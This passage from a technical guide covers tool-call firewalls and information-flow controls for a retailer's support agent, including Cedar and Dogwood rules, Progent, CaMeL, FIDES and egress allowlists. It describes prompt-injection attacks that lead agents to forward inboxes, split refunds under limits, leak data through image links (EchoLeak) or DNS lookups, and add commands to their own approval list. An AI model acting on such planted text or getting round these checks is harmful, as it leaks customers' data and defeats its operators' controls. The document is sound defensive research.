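        resource == Server::"payments")
when { context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
       context.input.amount_cents <= 50000 &&
       context.approved };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount_cents > 50000 };
```

The firewall sets `context.approved` to true only after an employee has approved that exact call. The model cannot set it.

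Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the firewall needs another way to recognise calls it should hold for approval. It can evaluate each denied call again as if an employee had approved it. If the result changes to "allow", the firewall sends the call to an employee.

| Refund | Without approval | With approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | Allow, under the first rule | Not needed | Goes through |
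| $180 | Deny, because no rule permits it | Allow, under the second rule | Waits for an employee |
| $900 | Deny, under the prohibition | Deny, under the prohibition | Refused |

Because the retailer put the limits in the permissions, an amount that nobody anticipated matches no rule, and the firewall refuses it. If the retailer had permitted all refunds and relied on the prohibition to block those above $500, a call with a negative amount would have passed.

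Limits are easy to get slightly wrong. In AWS's example, John is supposed to be able to refund $500 or less, but the rule only allows amounts under 500, so he could not refund exactly $500. The retailer should test its own policy with amounts of 5000, 5001, 50000 and 50001 cents. It should also check that the server and the policy use the same unit, because a limit of 50000 would allow a $50,000 refund if the server took amounts in dollars.

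### Four refunds of $45

Suppose a customer has placed four orders of $45 each and writes that all four parcels arrived broken. The agent issues four refunds. The policy allows each call because its amount is 4500. The payments server finds no duplicates because each refund is for a different charge, and a limit on the total refunded per order doesn't stop them either. The customer receives $180 without any employee seeing the case, although a single refund of $180 would have required approval.

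Cedar can't detect this from the calls alone. As InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains, the same request always gets the same answer, whatever happened before it. To limit the total, the retailer has to supply the history as part of the request:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.refunded_24h + context.input.amount_cents > 5000 }
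unless { context.approved };
```

The field `refunded_24h` records the amount this customer has received in refunds in the last 24 hours. The first refund brings the total to $45 and goes through. The second would bring it to $90, so the firewall holds it for an employee to review, and the employee can see that two more are coming. A similar rule can block refunds that would bring the total above $500.

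AWS built Dogwood for rules of this kind. It extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls, such as how often an action ran or the total amount it moved. One example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* forbids transfers once their total over five minutes reaches 3,000, so if an agent attempts three transfers of 1,000 in that time, the third fails.

Such a limit can fail when calls arrive at the same time. InfoQ recounts a case from AWS in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, it allows all three because none has finished yet. Counting requested transfers instead would block the third. The four refunds would also get past the limit if the retailer counted only completed refunds.

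A total can also reset to zero. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that Dogwood's history in its gateway covers one session, and that the caller supplies the session identifier. Anyone who can start a new session therefore gets a new allowance. Adding or updating one of these rules also ends the sessions in progress, and new ones start with an empty history.

The payments server is a better place to keep the total, because it records every refund from every session. It has to check the total and reserve the new amount in one indivisible step, or two simultaneous calls could both read the old total.

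Keeping the total there also means that software can still analyse the rules. It can take a set of Cedar rules and prove, for example, that no request for more than $500 can ever succeed. According to InfoQ, a policy set that uses Dogwood's history conditions can't be analysed this way. The retailer's rule reads the total as an ordinary field, so it remains plain Cedar. The analysis still can't prove that the payments server calculated the total correctly.

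### Letting a model draft the policy

The same refund policy applies whether the employee asked about a double charge or a late parcel. A policy written for each task could be much narrower, but nobody can write one by hand for every request. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts the policy for each task and ordinary software enforces it.

A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is on a list or match text against a pattern. For each call, Progent checks the prohibitions first, then the permissions, and blocks the call if nothing matches. Each rule also specifies whether Progent stops the agent, asks the user or returns a message after a refusal.

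By default, it returns a message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try other tools or arguments. As with any refusal that includes a reason, the support agent could learn from this message to split a refund into smaller amounts, so the cumulative limit matters more with this setting.

In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The model that drafts the policy sees only this request and the list of tools, and its first policy permits a search for that one email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack. The model then proposes to permit reading mail, looking up the Slack account and posting messages. Once the agent has found the account name, `alice`, the model proposes to permit messages only to that account.

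One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent obeys and calls the email tool. No rule permits that call, so Progent blocks it, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

#### Comparing the old policy with the new one

The drafting model reads material that an attacker may have written, so Progent doesn't apply its proposals unconditionally. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

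A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. Progent applies narrowings automatically, while expansions need approval. The set of permitted calls therefore can't grow between approvals, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, compares the draft policy with the old one. For each tool, it searches for a call that the draft allows and the old policy doesn't. Suppose the old policy permits refunds of up to $50 to customer C-2093, and the draft permits refunds of up to $40 to anyone. The draft has a lower limit, but it is still an expansion because only the draft allows a $10 refund to another customer.

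An organisation can also write fixed rules that apply to every task. Progent evaluates these first, and the drafted policy cannot override them, whether they forbid an action or allow it. Because the drafted policy can't restrict an action that a fixed rule allows, even for a particular task, the retailer should keep its fixed permissions few and narrow.

#### Attack success, utility and overhead

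Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the drafting model. They left out two attacks that only steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. The attack success rate depended on who approved expansions.

| Handling of expansions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| The first policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Software approves every expansion | 1.0% |
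| Software refuses every expansion | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model drafts before it reads anything from outside. The 0% figure is based on the assumption that the reviewer never grants an unrestricted right to send money and always notices a malicious address.

When software approved every expansion, utility stayed close to what it was with no defence. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools before the task began, reduced utility more and stopped fewer attacks. It couldn't permit a tool for one recipient and block it for another.

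On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and hand-written rules stopped them all. Progent also helped models that already resisted attacks well, reducing the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%.

The overhead figure covers only approvals, which 6% of updates on AgentDojo required. At that rate, if the support agent handled 500 cases a day with ten updates each, employees would have to judge 300 expansions a day. Progent also calls a model before each task and after each tool call, and Shi and colleagues don't report how much time or money this adds.

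### When the drafting model is misled

An attacker who knows about Progent can target the model that drafts its policies instead of the agent. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks. One planted an instruction to allow all tools if the model reading it was updating a policy. Another told the model to permit whatever the attack needed, and the third used AgentVigil, a program that automatically searches for effective injections. The attack success rate rose only marginally.

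In these tests, though, software approved every expansion, so the solver's verdict blocked nothing. The results, including the 1.0% in the table, show that GPT-4o was hard to mislead as a drafter with these particular attacks. An attacker with better wording could get through this configuration.

If software refuses every expansion, the wording no longer matters, because no wording can make the solver classify an expansion as a narrowing. But this setting would also have stopped the legitimate task from Alice's email, since the first policy permitted only a search.

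Even then, the solver only compares a new policy with the previous one and doesn't determine whether either suits the task. For one step in the example, the agent was allowed to message anyone on Slack. An injection during that step could have made the agent message the attacker without any expansion of the policy. The retailer can avoid such gaps by limiting replies to the address on the customer's record from the start.

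Progent also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. If an employee pastes a customer's letter into the request, the first policy depends on the customer's text too. And if refunds are part of the task, the agent can issue an undeserved $40 refund after reading a misleading message, without needing a wider policy.

Christodorescu and colleagues consider it an open problem to update a policy safely while untrusted text is in the model's context. They suggest policy languages that let software work out how a new rule changes an agent's overall privileges. Progent does this for tool calls, but a person or a fixed rule still has to decide which expansions of privilege are justified.

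### Hand-written rules in AWS's gateway

AWS takes the more conservative approach of having staff write the policy and keeping it fixed during a task. Its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that stores Cedar policies in an engine attached to a gateway. Security staff can edit the rules without changing the agent's code.

Rules can use facts from the caller's access token as well as the call's arguments. In an example from AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, a clinician may reschedule appointments only for patients in her own panel. The retailer can also make its rules depend on the task this way. If the broker records the type of task in the token, a rule can permit refunds for a double charge and refuse them for a late parcel.

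AWS also offers to draft Cedar rules from a plain-English description, but tells users to verify them. The model writes these rules before any customer's letter arrives, so an employee has time to review them. However, a mistake in a rule affects every session until someone finds it.

The gateway has a trial mode, `LOG_ONLY`, which records what each rule would have decided. The retailer can run a new policy in this mode for a week and look for legitimate calls it would have refused. It then has to remember to switch to enforcement. *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* describes a test by the consultancy Classmethod in which a $2,000 refund went through because the engine was in this mode.

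Two settings share the same name, one for a single policy and one for the whole engine. According to AWS's documentation, an engine in `LOG_ONLY` enforces nothing, whatever mode each policy has. Reading the policy is therefore not enough to confirm that it works, so the retailer should also send a test refund of $900 and check that it fails.

### Hiding tools until the task needs them

A firewall can also keep the model from seeing tools it isn't allowed to call. AWS's gateway already leaves tools denied by a policy off the model's tool list. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (June 2026), Iyer and Babu go further and recalculate the list at every step.

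In this design, staff describe each tool by the facts it requires, the facts it produces and its risk. Software uses these descriptions to plan the steps from the current state to the goal, and shows the model only the tools for the next step. A risky tool also needs an authorization fact. If a user asks for a reply to Dana's email, the send tool stays hidden until the system records that the recipient is confirmed.

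The software picks the route with the lowest score, where each step costs 1 plus a penalty:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. With λ at 2, a single high-risk step scores 9, so the software chooses any route of up to eight low-risk steps over it. If no trusted step can establish the authorization, the software shows no risky tool and asks a person for help.

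Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 invented tasks with 100 simulated tools. The test agent was a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction it could. With all tools visible, it made the attacker's call in every trial. Hiding tools that the next step didn't need reduced the rate to 25%, and requiring authorization reduced it to zero, without lowering the share of tasks completed. Seven language models had the same rates of 25% and zero. Adding the authorization requirement raised the models' average use of tokens (the units of text they process) from 2,101 to 2,456 per task.

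These results follow largely from how the test was built. The software didn't let the agent call hidden tools, and the 25% is the share of attack tasks to which the researchers had added a tempting shortcut. Some of the authorizations are also weak. In the benchmark, reading an email is enough to record its deletion as approved. When the researchers let planted text write the authorization facts, the attack success rate returned to 25%.

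Hiding tools also doesn't restrict the arguments an agent passes to the tools it can still see. If the support agent may send mail, it can send to any address unless another rule checks the recipient.

| | Hand-written Cedar | Progent | Iyer and Babu's tool hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Staff | A model, within fixed rules from staff | Staff, as descriptions of each tool |
| Whether permissions follow the task | Only if trusted software supplies the task | Yes | Yes |
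| Whether it checks arguments | Yes | Yes | No |
| What planted text can still do | Cause any harmful call that the rules permit | The same, and prompt requests for wider permissions | Misuse any visible tool |

For an agent with eleven actions and a few kinds of task, hand-written rules and a short tool list are the best choice. The retailer can read the whole policy and knows in advance what each task needs. Progent makes more sense for a general assistant whose users might ask for almost anything.

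### Enforcement in the host, the gateway or the service

The retailer can enforce these rules in the host, the gateway or the service. Each place suits different rules and leaves different calls unchecked. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* shows enforcement in the host, with Cedar running alongside the agent.

| Place | Rules that fit there | Calls it misses |
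|---|---|---|
| Host | Which tools the current task may use | Calls from any other program |
| Gateway | Limits shared by all agents and connectors | Calls that go straight to a tool server |
| Tool server or service | Amounts, duplicates and whose record it is | Calls to other services |

The retailer has good reasons to put most rules in one gateway. If the retailer later adds a second agent for its warehouse, the same limits apply to it without anybody copying them. The gateway also records every decision in one log. A gateway can also restrict calls to a remote server that another company runs, where the retailer can't install a policy engine of its own.

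At a 2026 conference for MCP developers, Michael Schwartz, the founder of the identity software company Gluu, objected that this design treats all traffic beyond the gateway as trusted (Biometric Update, *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*). That conflicts with zero trust, the principle that a request's position in the network is no reason to trust it. Schwartz wants a policy engine in every service, and favours Cedar because software can analyse it.

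Schwartz's objection is right about anything that can reach a service without passing through the gateway, such as a script on the same network or another employee's agent. But under his remedy, every engine produces its own log, and he accepts that people will need better tools to make use of them all. The copies of the rules can also stop matching if an employee lowers the refund limit in one place and forgets to change it in another.

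The retailer doesn't have to put every rule in both the payments server and the gateway. The payments server should check the token, the amount and the customer's running total, since it has the records and every refund passes through it. The gateway can decide which agents may use which tools and which calls need approval. A fault in the gateway could then let through a $180 refund that nobody approved, but the payments server would still block one for $900.

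### Tool limits that only the agent obeyed

A demonstration order system built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, shows what happens if the service checks nothing. Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, describes the system, which he built for a conference and examined in November. An orchestrator agent delegated work to three specialist agents for sales, finance and inventory, which all used one MCP server with eight tools. Sales could use four tools, and finance and inventory could use two each.

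Those limits held for the agents. The finance agent could not look up inventory, even under a prompt injection, because Copilot Studio did not offer it that tool. But when Gomez looked for the corresponding check in the server's code, he found no authentication at all. He had also opened a public route to the server that allowed anonymous visitors, so anyone with the address could use all eight tools while that route was open.

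Gomez doesn't blame Copilot Studio, which worked as documented. He had written the server himself and mistaken a list of tools for an access control. He thinks the mistake is easy to make, but this was one person's demonstration, and he doesn't report that anyone abused the open server.

To close the gap, Gomez suggests moving the permissions into the server. Microsoft's SQL MCP Server can restrict each role to particular tables and fields, and applies those restrictions to every tool. He warns that its standard tools are generic. A tool list that allows `read_records` can't limit which records the agent reads, so the server's rules have to. A developer can also register a fixed database query as a named tool, so that the tool list still limits what the agent can query.

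### Conditions that every arrangement must meet

The retailer's rules protect it only if every call passes through a check, wherever the rules are kept. Progent's proxy, for example, can't check calls to tools that are built into the agent and don't use MCP. AWS's history rules don't control requests between a gateway and an agent runtime in a different account or region, so moving a component can remove a limit without anyone noticing. The retailer should list every route to its payments server and attempt a forbidden refund through each one, including from the machine where the agent runs scripts.

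The firewall also has to refuse calls when it can't complete the check. If an AWS engine contains history rules and a request arrives without a session identifier, the gateway rejects it. Classmethod's Cedar setup denies every tool if it can't identify the caller. The retailer can test this by switching off the policy engine on a test system and requesting a $5 refund, which should be refused.

If the firewall refuses calls by default, an outage stops the agent, and an administrator under pressure may be tempted to bypass the firewall. Employees therefore need a way to answer customers and issue refunds by hand. If the payments server doesn't confirm a refund, the firewall should count it towards the customer's total until someone establishes that it never happened.

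Finally, the agent must not be able to change its own policy. In the attack on Amp, planted instructions led the agent either to add commands to the list of those that ran without approval or to connect to the attacker's server. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend preventing the agent from changing files that hold these settings and requiring a person to approve any edit. The retailer should keep its policy on a machine that the agent's scripts and credentials can't reach.

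The data the rules depend on needs the same protection. An agent that could reset `refunded_24h` or set `approved` to true could make the rules allow a refund without editing the policy.

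## Controlling combinations of tools and outgoing data

Apart from the running total on refunds, the retailer's rules check each call by itself. A session can therefore leak data even when the firewall correctly allows each call in it. Suppose employees tire of approving routine reports of lost parcels, and the retailer adds an exception that lets the agent email any address at its courier's domain without approval. A customer then asks where her parcel is, and the agent makes three calls.

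1. It fetches the tracking page from the courier's site, which is on the list of permitted sites.
2. It reads the customer's record, which the session's token covers.
3. It sends an email to an address at the courier's domain.

In the tracking page's comment field for drivers, one driver has written that reports of lost parcels must include the customer's full record and go to his own mailbox at the courier. The agent follows the instruction and sends him the customer's phone number and order history. This is the lethal trifecta again, though every call was permitted. To stop it, the firewall has to track what the agent has already read in the session.

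### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1970s, and it is especially needed for agents. In a table of 11 real attacks on agents, Christodorescu and colleagues identify a failure of secure information flow in almost every one.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. One records whether it is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything that software or a model derives from several pieces takes the stricter label of each kind. One untrusted input makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. For data z derived from x and y:

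readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If employees and a customer may read the customer's record, and employees and a courier may read the courier's price list, only employees may read a message based on both.

In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace which inputs affected an output. But any part of a language model's context may have influenced its output, so the cautious approach is to give each output the combined labels of everything in the context. The session's label then becomes stricter as the agent reads more, and the session is tainted once it includes anything untrusted.

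The retailer can now write a rule for the whole session. If the session is tainted, the agent may send data without approval only when

recipients ⊆ readers

which means that everyone who receives the data is already permitted to read it. A trusted session may send private data further, on the assumption that the employee asked for that. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use the same rule for tools that send data out. Under it, the driver's attack fails at the last step.

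| Step | Session's trust label afterwards | Who may read the session's data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee asks about the parcel | Trusted | Anyone | None needed |
| The agent fetches the tracking page | Untrusted | Anyone | Allow |
| The agent reads the customer's record | Untrusted | Employees and the customer | Allow |
| The agent writes to the driver's mailbox | Untrusted | Employees and the customer | Hold for approval |

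A reply to the customer would pass this rule because she may read her own record, but the retailer's tiers still require an employee to approve the reply.

The retailer has to supply the labels itself, because the Model Context Protocol's proposed sensitivity annotations are still drafts. It can label most data by source, but some results need a label for each field. For example, most of a customer's record is the retailer's own data, but the customer may have typed the delivery note. If the retailer labels the courier's whole site as trusted, the driver's message passes the check.

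The rule also blocks honest reports of lost parcels, because these start from the tracking page and need the customer's address. The retailer could let the courier read the customer's name, address and tracking number, but that doesn't help once the model has read the entire record, because everything it writes afterwards carries the record's strictest label.

Prompt Flow Integrity, CaMeL and FIDES address this by keeping some data away from the model that plans. They build on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has little or no access to tools.

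### Prompt Flow Integrity

In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) divide the agent into a trusted agent with full privileges and an untrusted agent that has none by default.

1. The trusted agent receives the employee's request and fetches the tracking page.
2. Software stores the page's text and gives the trusted agent only a reference, such as `#DATA0`.
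3. The trusted agent asks an untrusted agent to read `#DATA0` and return the delivery status. The untrusted agent starts with a fresh context, so it cannot see the customer's record.
4. Software stores the answer too, and gives the trusted agent the reference `#DATA1`.
5. The trusted agent writes a reply containing `#DATA1`, and software substitutes the text when the call runs.

The driver's comment never enters the trusted agent's context, so it can't add an email to the task. The comment could still affect the reply's content, for instance by supplying a false delivery date or a link to a fraudulent site. Kim and colleagues call this data injection. The attack needs no planted instruction, so a defence that only keeps instructions away from the planner doesn't stop it.

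Their software therefore alerts the user when a reference appears in the final answer or in a call that the untrusted agent could not make itself. It also alerts the user when the trusted agent asks to treat untrusted text as instructions, which it must do to follow an installation guide from the web, for example. The alert shows the text, its source and where it would go.

The software guarantees that untrusted text can't reach a privileged action without an alert, but it doesn't guarantee secrecy in general. In one of the paper's examples, the agent sends a user's calendar to a colleague without any alert, because the user trusts the calendar. The software would also raise no alert if the support agent misread a request and mailed a customer's record to the wrong colleague.

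Kim and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on AgentDojo, to which they added data injection attacks. Attacks succeeded on 39% to 81% of tasks without the defence, depending on the model, and on none with it. However, the researchers counted an attack as stopped whenever the software raised an alert, so the 0% result depends on users refusing when they should.

The share of tasks the agent completed while withstanding attack rose from 27.8% to 55.7% on average. The software raised 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asks about every call. Tasks took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens. In about three-quarters of the failures the defence introduced, the model had misused a reference or asked the untrusted agent a badly formed question, errors that more capable models may make less often.

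### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the planning model writes its whole plan as a restricted Python program before any tool runs. It sees the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. A simplified plan for the parcel might be:

```python
page = fetch_page("https://courier.example/track/81734")
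status = ask_reader("Extract the delivery status", page)
record = read_record("C-2093")
send_mail(record.email, status)
```

The function `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, which has no tools. An interpreter executes the plan line by line and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. A value computed from others inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

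The driver's comment can change the value of `status`, but it can't add a line to the program. The tags matter most when a plan takes a consequential value, such as a recipient, from untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL mathematically, gives an example in which the quarantined model extracts an address from an email. The address stays tagged as untrusted, so a policy can block sending private data to it.

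*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it can't create a new one.

The branch a plan takes can also reveal private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a plan that branches on the quarantined model's answer after that model has read private notes. Planted text makes the answer 1 exactly when the notes contain 1, so an attacker who can see which branch ran learns whether the notes contain 1. Tags that follow only the data do not detect this leak, because no private value appears in any argument. The retailer would have the same problem if a plan messaged the courier only when a customer's record showed an earlier complaint.

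#### Tests on newer models

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents, with one agent assigning the work. They ran 949 attacks against each model. Because they switched off CaMeL's data policies, the results measure hijacked plans and provide little evidence about leaked data.

| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
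| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5's score without CaMeL doesn't show that it is immune to attack. The researchers point out that in large tests, adaptive attackers have broken every frontier model included. The benchmark's own attacks are now too weak to measure how much protection CaMeL adds to the strongest models.

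CaMeL's drawbacks are easier to see. On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt.

Every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. The first agent treated a web page as untrusted data but pasted text from it into a request to a second agent, whose planning model read the request as coming from its user. The support agent could do the same by including a customer's letter in its instructions to the refund agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more agents has this vulnerability if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

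The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each handover between agents separate fields for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its tags when it reaches the next agent. Multi-CaMeL stopped the remaining attacks but lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their labels, gives the planning model more of what tools return. The model chooses one step at a time, like an ordinary agent. When a tool returns a result, software compares each part's label with the session's current label. It gives the planner any part that would not change the session's label and hides the rest in named variables. On the tracking page, the planner might get the courier's own timestamps but not the drivers' comments.

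The planner can pass a hidden variable to a tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it, which taints the session. Software checks the labels before every tool call. The strictest of the example policies allows a consequential call only if the session and the arguments are trusted, and allows data to be sent only to its permitted readers.

FIDES can also account for how much information an answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while free text can carry a set of instructions. The planner might ask whether a driver reported damage, and the retailer's policy could let it act on the answer even though the driver's comment is untrusted. A dishonest driver could make the answer wrong, but couldn't use it to give the agent a new task.

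The formal guarantee is called explicit secrecy. Suppose two states of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, differ only in private values, so an outsider can't tell them apart. If g is the combined effect on that data of any series of steps the agent takes, the outsider must also be unable to tell g(d₁) from g(d₂). Private data therefore can't flow directly into a public place. An outsider may still infer something about the private data from which steps the agent took, as with CaMeL's branches, or from their timing. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee impractical because it would forbid nearly every public action after a private read.

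The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks on, but the researchers excluded them. Their reasons for such exclusions include that the policy permitted the action or that the attack only altered a message's text. A retailer might still count an altered message to a customer as a successful attack.

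The checks reduced utility considerably. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| AgentDojo setting | Basic agent without checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding data recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the policy already lets a tainted session use many of the tools. A stronger model helped with the travel tasks, and OpenAI's o1 completed 68% of them with FIDES. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it.

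These tests also gave FIDES better labels than most organisations will have. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas the retailer has to guess which fields an attacker might reach.

Correct labels don't ensure good judgement either. In one banking test, the user asked the agent to change the password if any transaction looked suspicious. The agent changed it because one amount was large, without opening the transaction's description, and every check passed.

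| | Prompt Flow Integrity | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the planning model sees | The request, trusted results, and references to the rest | The request and tool descriptions | The request, results that leave the session's label unchanged, and anything it opens |
| Where the check occurs | At tool calls, the final answer, and requests to follow untrusted text | In the interpreter, before each tool call | In the agent's loop, before each tool call |
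| What happens if the check fails | The user decides | The interpreter denies the call | The software blocks the call |
| What can still go wrong | The user approves a harmful alert | Planted text alters a value, or a branch reveals a private fact | Planted text alters a value, or the order of calls reveals a private fact |

### When labels block useful work

The main objection to labels is that they spread until the agent can do almost nothing. Nearly every support session starts with a customer's letter, so a simple tracker would mark the whole session as tainted as soon as the agent read the letter. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that defences of this kind have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

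Hiding the letter works when its contents don't affect the sequence of calls. An employee who asks the agent to report a parcel's status has already determined the steps, but if she asks it to do whatever the customer wants, it can't plan without reading the letter. Costa and colleagues classify only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks as depending on data in this way, compared with about 43% of those in banking and Slack. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen, also finds that this dependence is the main limit on utility. A planner that doesn't know what will be on the screen has to write a branch for each possibility.

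The retailer can avoid much of the problem by having employees choose a type of case, such as a double charge or a late parcel. Each type has a known sequence of calls, and a quarantined model can fill in the details from the letter.

More precise tracking can also reduce the spread of labels. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that finds which earlier messages influenced a model's answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone, so that it needs only their labels. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists more recent systems, including Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a call.

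Checking the plan early doesn't loosen any label, but it saves the agent from failing near the end of a long task. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, turns the plan into a map of every path it could take and tests that map before any tool runs. One of its rules reads, in slightly simplified form:

AG(send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", so no path may send money if untrusted data determined the recipient or the amount. If the software finds a path that breaks this rule, it describes the path to the planning model, which can then revise the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

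Kolluri and colleagues offer the strongest answer to the objection. They argue that earlier tests compared label-based agents with unprotected ones, but real products often ask a person before every consequential action. It is fairer to compare how much each agent can do before it has to ask.

Their system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives the planning model the labels and policies so it can look for a permitted route. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which makes that data trusted for the rest of the task. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. The table shows the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5. The last column gives the total number of approvals across all tasks each agent completed.

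| Agent | Completed without any approval | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asking before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| FIDES, asking when a check fails | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

So labels can let an agent do more work unattended than an agent that always asks. But more depends on each endorsement, because if an employee endorses a letter without noticing a planted line, the agent may treat that line as an instruction for the rest of the task. The researchers counted approvals only on harmless tasks and assumed that people would stop every attack. Prudentia also costs more to run than a basic agent with labels. With GPT-4o, the average workspace task cost 3.9 cents, compared with 1.0 cent for the basic agent.

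For the support agent, fixed case types and a quarantined reader should cover most letters, and endorsement is best reserved for unusual ones. Like Progent, all these designs depend on the employee's request being trustworthy. They also depend on the tools being trustworthy, so they can't stop a mail server like `postmark-mcp` from copying messages. The retailer therefore needs to limit how data can leave as well.

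### Destinations, links and scripts

The simplest egress control is an allowlist, which names the only destinations the agent's software may contact. It blocks connections to an attacker's own server, but it is much weaker if a listed service can pass data to other people. The courier's domain could do this because it also hosted the drivers' mailboxes. GitHub could too, because an agent could publish private code there without contacting any other site.

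EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, relayed private data through a trusted Microsoft service. An attacker sent an employee an email with planted instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents, then write an answer containing an image whose address included some of the private text. The browser would request that address automatically to load the image. Microsoft permitted images only from certain domains, but a Microsoft service on one of them would fetch outside addresses on request, so it passed the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

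Before the retailer adds a destination to the allowlist, it should therefore check whether outsiders can read what the agent writes there, whether the service forwards requests, and whether anyone can open an account. An allowlist entry for a file-storage service covers an attacker's folder there as well as the retailer's. To distinguish between them, the gateway can check the account in each request or attach the retailer's credential itself.

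Page addresses can also leak data. A tracking address on the courier's site has to contain a parcel number, and a field long enough for that number could hold a customer's phone number instead. The retailer can have software build the address from the order record, so that the model chooses which parcel to look up but never writes the address.

Links and images in a draft can send data out, even though the retailer put drafting mail in tier 0 because only employees see drafts. If an employee's mail program loads a remote image in a draft, whoever runs the image's server receives a request before she has approved anything. The retailer should show drafts as plain text, or at least block remote images. Links should display their full address, and the host should refuse to open links to unlisted sites, because an employee could otherwise send the data herself by clicking.

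Scripts can bypass all these checks by opening connections directly. If the support agent needs to run code, for example to add up a customer's refunds, the code should run in a sandbox that contains only the files for that job, with no stored credentials and no network access. The sandbox should also block DNS lookups, which the `ping` attack on Claude Code used to send out secrets. In Kim and colleagues' operating system tests, the untrusted agent's commands similarly ran in a sandbox that could reach only shared files.

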